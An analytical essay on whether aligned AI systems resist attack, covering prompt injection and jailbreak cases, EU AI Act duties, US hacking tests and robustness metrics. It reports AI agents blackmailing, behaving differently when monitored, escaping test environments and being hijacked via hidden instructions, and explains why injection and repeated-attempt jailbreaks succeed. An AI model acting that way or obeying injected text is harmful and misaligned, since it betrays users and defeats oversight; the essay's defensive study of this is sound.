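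As with the sticker, this failure can happen by accident. An applicant might download a CV template and forget to delete a line of white text in which the template's designer told users to write a glowing summary. The screening program might then write a glowing summary of the applicant, even though nobody had attacked it. A recruiter who wanted protection against deliberate instructions would presumably want it against accidental ones too.

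The cybersecurity provision of the AI Act refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and it is unclear whether this includes a paying user who jailbreaks a model. The customer has a contract with the provider and permission to use the model, so on a literal reading they are neither unauthorised nor a third party. On a broader reading, the provider authorised only ordinary use, so a customer who tries to get around the model's restrictions is acting without authorisation. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks nearer to cybersecurity than to robustness, since resistance to them protects against misuse, but that does not settle who counts as a third party.

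The broader reading seems more sensible. If paying customers fell outside the provision, an attacker could escape it by buying a subscription. However, the broader reading makes the provider's terms of use important, because they would help determine which requests count as attacks, and a provider could write them so strictly that requests made out of ordinary curiosity became unauthorised.

The jailbreak also exposes a gap in the definition of alignment. Makers and users usually want compatible things from a model, but here the user wants an answer that the maker trained the model to refuse. Calling the refusal aligned therefore assumes that the maker's limits take priority over the user's wishes. Most people would accept this assumption for a request to help build a weapon, but they might not if the maker had trained the model to refuse questions about the maker's own faults.

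### Does an aligned system have to resist attack?

There is a simple argument that alignment requires resistance to attack. An aligned system does what its makers and users intend, and a successful attack makes it do what the attacker intends instead. Alignment that disappears under attack will therefore fail in use wherever attackers can reach the system. On this view, the e-mail assistant isn't really aligned with the firm if any stranger can redirect it with a paragraph of text.

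One objection is that goals and competence are separate properties. A bank clerk who pays out on an excellent forgery is still loyal to the bank but needs to get better at spotting forgeries. Similarly, a tumour program that misreads an altered scan has made a mistake about the scan. Anthropic's blackmail experiment also supports the separation, since its agent was competent but used means that its users would have rejected. A system could also resist every attempt to redirect it while pursuing a goal that its makers never wanted, which would make it harder to correct.

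The objection works for the tumour program but less well for the e-mail assistant. A forgery changes what the clerk believes about a cheque, but not her aims. The assistant may perfectly understand a message telling it to forward the latest contracts to an outside address, and then do so. Better reading skills would not prevent this and could make the assistant more vulnerable, because a model that knew no French would be safe from instructions hidden in French.

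Developers train these models to follow instructions because that makes them useful. Nothing inside the model separates commands from data, as David C points out, so the same training can lead a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The weakness is partly a by-product of trying to align the model.

A defender of the objection could say that the assistant's goal was always to obey the firm, and that it merely mistook a stranger for the firm. This is a fair description, and it suggests making models better at recognising where an instruction came from. But the description would be hard to check, because testers learn about a model's goals mostly from its behaviour, which is the same on either account. The objection seems right that alignment and resilience are different properties with different remedies, but that is no reason for the firm to rely on one without the other.

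In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) helped frame the question of whether models trained to be helpful and harmless stay that way when a user deliberately constructs the worst possible input. Their automated text attacks mostly failed. To check whether this was evidence of safety, they built test cases for which a brute-force search had already shown that a successful input existed. The attacks mostly missed those inputs too, so their failure on the real models was only weak evidence that the models were safe. Models that accepted images as well as text were much easier to attack, and small changes to a picture could make them produce harmful text.

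*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) argues that there is a theoretical limit to alignment. The paper treats a model's output as a mixture of text from a well-behaved source and a badly behaved one, with training having given the latter a small weight. An attacker writes a prompt full of sentences that the badly behaved source is more likely to produce than the well-behaved one. Each such sentence shifts the weight towards the badly behaved source, because the model continues a text in keeping with what came before.

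As an invented example, suppose that the badly behaved source starts with a weight of one in a thousand and that each sentence of the prompt doubles its odds. After about ten sentences, the two sources are equally likely. If better training makes the starting weight a thousand times smaller, or one in a million, the attacker needs about twenty sentences, only ten more than before. Only training that removed the bad behaviour completely would defeat the method.

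The proof shows that suitable prompts exist, but not that an attacker could find them in a reasonable time. It assumes that the bad behaviour is distinct enough from the good for a prompt to favour one over the other. It also concerns only the model, so a firm could still limit message length, filter the model's output or require approval before the assistant sends anything. The result is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it does not show that resilient systems are impossible.

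Later work has not solved the problem, and agents have made it more pressing. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that content filters, refusals and robustness tests work best against a single harmful request, such as asking how to make an illegal weapon. These safeguards are much less effective when harm develops over a long series of actions that may each look harmless.

The three demands are hard to separate in the case of a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run in its office. Employees persuaded the agent to give them steep discounts. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried an improved version at its headquarters, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The cause may have been poor business sense, too much eagerness to please, or customers who set out to exploit the agent. Probably all three contributed, and making the agent less accommodating might address each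 of them to some extent, but it would also lead the agent to turn down some reasonable requests.

Passing a security test would not establish alignment either. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. A tester who plays the attacker assumes that the system itself will not work against the defender, but an alignment test cannot assume this.

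### Being attackable and being able to attack

A model's resilience to attack is also different from its ability to attack others. The tumour program may be easy to fool but cannot break into a computer. A language model that writes excellent attack software may or may not be easy for a stranger to redirect.

Gardhouse and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of misuse. In the first, malicious actors run their own AI agents. A group probably backed by the Chinese state reportedly used agents based on Claude for cyber-espionage, an operation that depended on how good the model was at hacking. In the second, malicious actors hijack agents that belong to someone else. In one case, attackers got Google's Antigravity agent to steal users' credentials and code by hiding instructions in a website. Their success depended on how easily outsiders could redirect the agent.

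The two properties interact, however. Resistance to jailbreaks helps determine who can use a model's hacking skills, because a criminal gains little from a skill the model reliably refuses to use. Hijacking also becomes more serious as models become more capable. If the firm's e-mail assistant ran on a model that could find weaknesses in software, a stranger who hijacked it might gain access to much more than the mail archive. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent inside an AI company could act as a trusted insider and help steal the company's models.

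Testers can score the same behaviour differently depending on whether they are measuring a model's resilience to attack or its hacking ability. Unlike a high score for resilience, a high score for hacking ability is a warning. If a model refuses to write attack software, someone testing its resistance to jailbreaks records a success. Someone measuring its hacking ability has learned nothing about what it could do, and would want to find a way around the refusal.

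The voluntary tests that the US government finalised in August 2026 measure an AI model's ability to attack. They originate in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

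The US government has ordered a definite, possibly numerical, threshold for how capable a model is at hacking. The principles on resilience have no such threshold for how well a model resists attack. Knowing that a model is above the hacking threshold doesn't help predict whether a hidden sentence in an e-mail could take control of it. The order's long section on cyber defence mostly concerns government networks and other critical systems, which AI might help to attack or protect.

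In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) likewise describes the tests as gauging the offensive capabilities of frontier models before wider release. She notes that the White House completed the framework weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into real companies. When agents that nobody has hijacked break into companies, the problem is their alignment, or the controls around them, combined with an ability to attack. A model that withstood every jailbreak and injected instruction could still behave this way.

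The final framework might include tests of resilience that the order did not mention, but outsiders cannot check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework by 10 September. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the small Commerce Department centre that assesses the safety of new AI systems had stopped publishing its research. A firm choosing a model for its e-mail assistant would therefore have to look elsewhere for evidence that the model resists attack.

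## What the law means by an appropriate level of resilience

The EU's AI Act contains two main duties to resist attack. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

The tumour program counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. The program that scores CVs for a recruiter very probably does too, since employment is one of the areas the Act lists. An assistant that answers a firm's e-mail is probably not high-risk, although the language model inside it may fall under Article 55.

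### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, but it does not specify the level. Nolte and colleagues use neighbouring articles to work out how a vendor should determine it. The vendor must consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (Article 8), balance the Act's requirements against one another, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level (Article 9). The vendor has to keep repeating this exercise, so a level that was appropriate at launch may stop being appropriate when a new attack or a better defence appears.

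The Act therefore allows some residual risk. The vendor of the tumour program could admit that certain altered scans still fool the program, and argue that further adversarial training would make it miss more real tumours. An inspector could answer that the vendor had given too little weight to fraud. The Act sets out the issues they would dispute but does not settle which of them is right.

Under paragraph 2, the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but need not produce them itself. The paragraph names accuracy and robustness, and covers cybersecurity only through the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics". Because the Act treats deliberate attack as a matter of cybersecurity, the paragraph expressly covers a benchmark for changes of scanner but covers one for maliciously altered scans only if that phrase is interpreted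 to include it. Nolte and colleagues assume that the phrase does include such benchmarks, which seems reasonable.

Paragraph 3 requires vendors to declare in the instructions for use both accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Vendors choose the metric. Nolte and colleagues point out that this choice also affects how robust a model appears, because researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and disturbed data.

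Suppose a vendor tests its program on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. On clean scans, the program finds 45 of the tumours and makes 40 errors in all, so its accuracy is 96%. Under attack, it finds only 25 tumours and makes 60 errors, so its accuracy is 94%. The attack lowers accuracy by two percentage points, but it lowers the share of tumours found by 40 points, from 90% to 50%.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5, which deals with deliberate interference by "unauthorised third parties", requires them only to be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty to resist attacks is slightly weaker, and suggest this is because vendors largely control faults in a system and its surroundings but have less control over attackers.

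The wording supports this reading but doesn't settle it. Paragraph 5 requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a vendor is unlikely to be in breach whenever an attack succeeds. A strict reader could still take "resilient" as imposing that heavier duty, because it isn't qualified by "as possible". The suggested reason is less convincing, since a vendor has no more control over which scanner a hospital buys than over who tampers with the images.

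The two paragraphs also differ in that vendors must take technical and organisational measures against accidents, whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The cheapest defence against a dishonest employee may well be organisational, such as limiting who can handle image files before the program reads them. Nolte and colleagues think the omission matters less than it might, because Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to take both kinds of measure to follow the instructions for use. The vendor could put the restriction in the instructions, and the hospital would then have to apply it.

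Paragraph 5 ends by listing what technical solutions must address "where appropriate": data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The measures must cover detection and response as well as prevention, so the duty extends to limiting damage. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but Nolte and colleagues read the list as open-ended, and a prompt injection such as a hidden instruction in a CV arguably fits the Act's description of inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake". A vendor could object that a model which follows the hidden instruction has made no mistake, because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

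### Words without definitions

"Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues propose reading it as any flaw that lets someone exploit a weakness specific to AI, which is broad enough to include nearly everything else on the list. Programmers use "flaw" for a coding error, but the attacks listed before "model flaws" mostly work on models without such errors, and a term limited to coding errors would add little to ordinary software security.

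The Act also does not define "lifecycle", and elsewhere it uses "lifetime". Nolte and colleagues suggest that the two could be synonyms, or that "lifetime" could mean the years in use and "lifecycle" everything from design to retirement. If "lifecycle" includes design, vendors would have to consider attacks while designing the system, even though the Act generally exempts development and testing. This matters for poisoning because a backdoor enters during training, and a check of the finished product can easily miss it.

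"Consistently" is harder to define. Researchers often measure consistency by variance, which is how far a result strays from its average over time. But low variance alone doesn't make a program resilient. If an attack succeeds against one program 8% of the time every month, and against another between 2% and 6% of the time, the second is always safer despite being less consistent. It is also unclear what consistency requires when the program stays the same and attackers improve. Nolte and colleagues want standards to explain how to measure consistency and how much to require.

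### Testing a system through its parts

Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues try to resolve this mismatch by reading the article as requiring vendors to assess each component separately. They point to paragraph 5, which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as separate things to protect. The vendor would then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system.

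Combining them is difficult because an attacker can look for a way past several components at once. Suppose the tumour program has a filter that stops 90% of altered scans, and a model that on its own would misread 20% of them. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 2% of altered scans get past the filter and fool the model. But if most or all of the scans that get past the filter also fool the model, the figure could be as high as 10%. Separate tests of the filter and the model would give the same results in both cases. Nolte and colleagues recommend formally describing how a whole system is evaluated, including how its defences depend on one another.

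### Why so much depends on standards

A vendor can avoid much of this uncertainty by following a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a vendor who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

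Suppose a standard specified attacks that vendors of image classifiers should run and document. An inspector would presume that a vendor who did so had "appropriate" protection, unless there was a reason to doubt it. Standards are voluntary, so a vendor could comply with the law by another method, but it would then have to persuade the inspector that its protection was appropriate. Most vendors will presumably follow the standard because that is easier, so the committee that writes it will decide much of what "appropriate" means in practice.

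Standards can also affect who checks the product. Some product safety laws let manufacturers do their own assessment if they apply harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets a further condition for products that contain a high-risk AI system. Their manufacturers may use this option only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. If the standards left out cybersecurity and the Commission had not covered it in its own specifications, the manufacturer would need an outside assessor.

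One of the two other ways to show compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act, which counts as far as it covers the Article 15 requirements. Because the two Acts define cybersecurity differently, a vendor whose certificate covers both power failures and break-ins could reasonably wonder whether the part about power failures counts under the AI Act.

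The other way is through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements can also count as meeting those in Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A CV-scoring program might use this route, but the recruiter would still need to know whether the declaration covered hidden instructions in CVs or only matters such as passwords and software updates.

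### When the duties begin

The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity standard was still a draft in May 2026, and following a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. The European Union gave the late standards as one reason for the postponement.

| System | Main duty to resist attack | Date |
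|---|---|---|
| CV-scoring program (high-risk because of its use) | Article 15 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Tumour program (high-risk as a regulated product) | Article 15 | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Article 55 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Ordinary e-mail assistant | Neither, though Article 55 may cover its model | None |

Many products will be exempt from Article 15 for longer. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and selling one unit before then exempts later units of the same model. A vendor that first sells its tumour program in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include programs sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

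This exemption could discourage some vendors from fixing weaknesses. If retraining a model to resist a new attack counted as a significant change of design, a vendor that did so would take on all the high-risk duties.

Medical devices may also get different rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply in full. The vendor of the tumour program can't yet know whether its cybersecurity duty will be one of those parts.

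### General-purpose models and adversarial testing

A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities could significantly affect matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes this for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Nolte and colleagues report that Article 55 requires providers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and to conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The testers can be the provider's own staff or outsiders. An accompanying recital lists threats including model theft, unauthorised release and the "circumvention of safety measures", which describes a jailbreak.

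In its 2020 list, the expert group only asked developers whether they had red-teamed their system. Article 55 requires providers of these models to do such testing and document it. But it doesn't specify how many attacks a model must withstand, so a provider could test thoroughly, document a high attack success rate and still be unsure whether its protection was adequate.

It's unclear whether "adequate" means something different from "appropriate" in Article 15. Nolte and colleagues consider the possibility that "adequate" sets only a minimum, since a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider cannot foresee every threat. But they note that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word in both places. That is good evidence that the drafters meant the same thing by both words.

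Article 15 may require slightly more protection against accidents than against attacks, while Article 55 has no explicit robustness requirement. Providers covered by Article 55 must guard against jailbreaks, but the Act does not expressly require their models to cope with noisy data. Nolte and colleagues suspect that the omission results from political negotiation, because the first draft of the Act did not deal with general-purpose models.

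Article 55 also gives limited help to a firm choosing an e-mail assistant. The testing it requires concerns large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives examples such as a nuclear or chemical incident, an AI system that escapes human control, and the use of a model for hacking or large-scale manipulation. A hidden instruction that makes the assistant leak one firm's contracts would probably not count as harm on that scale. The provider also tests its model without knowing what permissions the firm will give the assistant.

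Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 to show how they meet these duties. According to the European Union's Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Providers may still find the code hard to ignore. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

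The AI Office's first questions to providers covered independent external evaluations, security, and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These questions give some idea of what the office wants from evaluations. A provider that has relied entirely on its own red team should probably be ready to explain why.

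### A more specific rule on jailbreaks

The Omnibus also added a narrower rule to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to a system that its provider never intended for this purpose if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

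This is close to a threat model in which the attacker is a user who may type anything but does not rebuild the system. Results that nobody can reproduce do not count. The recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable attempts to bypass them. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report.

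This rule describes the attacker, the means and the forbidden result, so a laboratory could design a reasonable test from it, even though "sufficiently" is as vague as "appropriate". Article 15 names types of attack but does not say how much an attacker may know or do, perhaps because it has to cover so many kinds of product.

### What the Commission has enforced

Article 15 does not yet apply, so nobody has enforced it. The AI Office can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines in relation to general-purpose models, as Help Net Security explains, but so far the office has mostly asked questions.

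The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other set dealt with safety and security, and the Commission did not name its recipients. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, so officials could check claims about resilience without relying on the provider's account.

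In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalties. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

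The companies' AI agents were the attackers in these incidents. Any proceedings would therefore probably concern how the companies assessed and controlled risk, and might reveal little about what counts as adequate protection against attack.

They could still settle whether the Act applies to a model that is not yet on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it does not. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The answer could also matter for resilience, since a thief might steal a model before its release.

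### Should the law be more exact?

One argument for an open-ended term is that attacks change faster than laws. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its list of attacks is already missing prompt injection. Because "appropriate" is tied to the state of the art, its meaning can change without a vote to amend the Act.

Critics can reply that this only moves the problem into the standards, which Nolte and colleagues warn may also fail to keep up with technology. A vendor might keep its presumption of conformity under an old standard while attackers used methods its writers had never considered. Standards bodies can revise a document without new legislation, but the delays so far give little reason to expect quick revisions.

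The other argument against setting limits is that uses differ: Article 15 covers medical software, credit scoring and university admissions, among much else. This is a good reason not to have a single limit for all high-risk systems. It is a weaker objection to a separate limit for each use, though somebody would have to justify each one.

The main argument against the open term is that providers cannot know whether they comply. Suppose two vendors develop similar tumour programs, and attackers can fool each one with 8 of every 100 altered scans. One vendor delays its launch for a year to improve its program, while the other decides that 8% is appropriate and starts selling. Neither will know who was right until an authority gives its view, and meanwhile the more careful vendor loses business. The hospital does not benefit either, because both vendors may claim to comply with the Act without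 telling it how easily an attacker could fool their programs.

Defenders can answer that businesses already have duties of this kind. Article 32 of the EU's data protection regulation requires appropriate security measures without setting a numerical limit. Legal scholars can also help make such terms more predictable. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art risk mitigation, and criteria for adjusting cybersecurity and other controls to the level of risk.

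The comparison with data protection is only partly convincing, because the state of the art is a more useful guide when established defences work reasonably well, as encryption does for stored data. Attackers have repeatedly defeated published defences for machine learning models, so a vendor could use the best defence available, satisfy the Act and still sell a program that is easy to fool.

The postponement of the high-risk duties is the best evidence on whether the open term "appropriate" works, and it mostly supports the critics. The legislators warned in the Omnibus that late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities, put the effective application of the duties at risk. If vendors had been able to work out an appropriate level themselves, missing standards would have been a much weaker reason for delay. Still, the legislators kept the word "appropriate" and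 changed the dates, which suggests they still expected the standards to supply the detail.

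## How resilience to attack can be measured

A standard can set a required level of resilience only if someone can measure resilience. For programs that sort inputs into categories, as the tumour program does, the usual measure is robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the program classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. If 9,999 permitted alterations of a scan leave the answer right and one makes it wrong, the scan counts as a failure. The measure is this strict because an attacker who can search through the permitted alterations needs only one that works.

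A threat model must specify which alterations the attacker may make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. In one of its rankings, the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, which should be too little to change what the picture shows. A similar limit for medical scans would rule out attacks that paint in a tumour.

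### Upper and lower bounds

Testers usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly, since even a small picture has too many permitted versions for a computer to check. Croce and colleagues note that for common kinds of alteration the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case. But testers can find lower and upper limits for the true value.

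The share of scans that survive an attack is an upper bound on the program's true robust accuracy. An alteration that fools the program proves that the scan fails, but an attack that finds none may have been too weak to find one that exists.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted alteration can change the program's answer on a particular scan. If the answer is also correct, the scan counts towards robust accuracy. A scan without a certificate may still be safe, because proof methods cannot prove every true case. The share of scans that are both certified and correctly answered is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

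Suppose a laboratory tests the tumour program on 1,000 scans and gets these results:

| Test | Scans still correct | What follows for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 950 | At most 95% |
| Weak attack | 700 | At most 70% |
| Stronger attack | 480 | At most 48% |
| Certificate | 400 | At least 40% |

The true value on these scans lies between 40% and 48%. For the 80 scans that account for the difference, the laboratory has found neither a harmful alteration nor a proof that none exists. A better attack might lower the upper bound, and a better proof method might raise the lower bound. A vendor that ran only the weak attack could truthfully report that 70% of scans survived, which is well above both bounds. The bounds apply only to these 1,000 scans. For new patients, sampling error would add about three percentage points of uncertainty at each end.

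Croce and colleagues use only attacks in their ranking because certificates often greatly understate a model's resilience, especially if the model was not trained with certification in mind. They run four attacks in sequence, trying each later attack only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed. This is better than averaging the attacks' success rates. If one attack fools a model on 30 of 100 scans and another fools it on 30 different ones, the average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on 60 scans.

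An attack can also fail because a defence hides information the attack needs, even if the program is not resilient. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to increase the program's error fastest. A defence that rounds off pixel values can leave the attack with no gradient to follow, even though the harmful alterations still exist. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker who knows about such a defence can recover the missing information in other ways, such as by querying the program. They consider tests to be of very limited use without adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defence, and want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the program's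 answers.

A standard set of attacks cannot reliably test every kind of model. Croce and colleagues therefore excluded three kinds from their ranking, including models that make random choices while classifying. Testers would have to design attacks specifically for each of these models, and two laboratories might design different ones.

Another objection is that the standard attacks are unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that simple software can detect alterations of 8 steps in 255 so easily that they would rarely succeed in practice. If the hospital runs such a detector, testing the program without it seems unfair. But the tester should then attack both together, since an attacker who knew about the detector would look for alterations that got past both.

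Carlini and colleagues agree that tests with small alterations match real threats poorly, but they defend the tests by arguing that a model that fails one will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The objection about detectors weakens that defence, because a model that fails the test could still be hard to attack inside a well-guarded system.

### How randomised smoothing produces a certificate

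One way to get a certificate is to add random noise to the input and let the program vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. For a program with two possible answers, the method is:

1. Choose a noise level, σ.
2. Make many copies of the scan and add random noise of that strength to every pixel of each copy.
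3. Run the original program on all the copies. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" program.
4. From the votes, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the original program gives this answer on a noisy copy.
5. If p is more than one half, calculate the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). No alteration smaller than R can change the smoothed program's answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

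The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel's brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one pixel by about 163 steps on a 255-step scale, 100 pixels by about 16 steps each, or 10,000 pixels by less than 2 steps each.

The method works because an alteration moves all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the noise is large compared with the alteration, the copies of the altered scan look much like the copies of the original, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case over all possible programs. If the winning answer has a share p of the vote, an alteration of size d leaves it with at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. In the example, an alteration of size 0.3 leaves the winning answer with at least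 75% of the vote. At 0.64 the guarantee falls to 50%, and the majority is no longer certain. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

Certificates take a lot of computing. Cohen and colleagues estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies per image, which kept the chance of an unjustified certificate to 0.1% and took 110 seconds per photograph on 2019 hardware. More copies bring diminishing returns. With σ = 0.5 and the same confidence level, 1,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of about 1.2, and 100,000 certify only about 1.9.

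A certificate of this kind also leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only alterations that are small by this one measure of size. Turning a scan by a few degrees changes a great many pixels, so it may well exceed the radius even though a radiologist would barely notice. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions that certify differently shaped sets of alterations, along with research that found limits to the method.
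- It shows that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. If the program always misses a certain kind of tumour, it can earn a large radius for doing so. A laboratory with labelled scans can count only the correct answers, but a hospital using the program on new patients cannot.
- It applies to the smoothed program. The original program gets no guarantee.
- An attacker may be able to force a close vote, in which case the smoothed program declines to answer. A hospital would then have to send those scans to a radiologist.
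- It doesn't cover poisoning or theft. If someone poisoned the training data, the certificate would apply to whatever the program had learned from them.

The method does not carry over to the e-mail assistant, because text has no obvious equivalent of a small amount of noise. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. For programs that classify text, Tamponi and colleagues report one definition of robustness as the number of words an attacker can swap before the classification changes. This definition suits attackers who have to start from an existing text, but a stranger writing to the assistant can compose the whole message. It is also unclear what a certificate would guarantee stays the same, since the assistant could answer most e-mails in many acceptable ways.

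A firm can still get guarantees by limiting what the assistant can do. If the assistant has no permission to send anything without approval, no message can make it send a contract by itself. But this guarantee is about the system, and it holds regardless of how the model responds to the message.

### Attack success over repeated attempts

For the e-mail assistant, testers usually report an attack success rate. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of attacked tasks in which the assistant follows the injected instructions or does something unsafe. An attack fails if the assistant refuses or ignores the instructions.

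The attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one scored 31%. The newer method had 392 chances to succeed on each harmful request, while the older one had a single chance. The percentages therefore measured different things, and the gap between them did not show that the newer method was better.

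Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an older language model. They sent each request 50 times, with a setting that makes the model's answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge of success. Much of the success that seemed to come from skilful attacks may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

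The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and real attempts often are not. Suppose testers try to make the assistant carry out 100 different malicious tasks, and on average 1% of attempts succeed. That average could arise in several ways:

| How success is distributed | Tasks achieved within 100 attempts each |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 1% chance per attempt | 63% |
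| Half the tasks have a 2% chance, the rest none | 43% |
| One task always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% |

A tester who measured only the average would use the formula to predict 63% in all three cases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by estimating how the chance of success varies from one request to another. In their model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small when many requests have almost no chance of success.

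Suppose that for half the requests, all of the first 100 attempts fail. If α is 0.4, about 20% of requests will still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts each. If every request were equally vulnerable, only about one in 1,000 would be. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate over 1,000, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against one model, the method that was less successful on the first attempt was the more successful of the two by the fifteenth.

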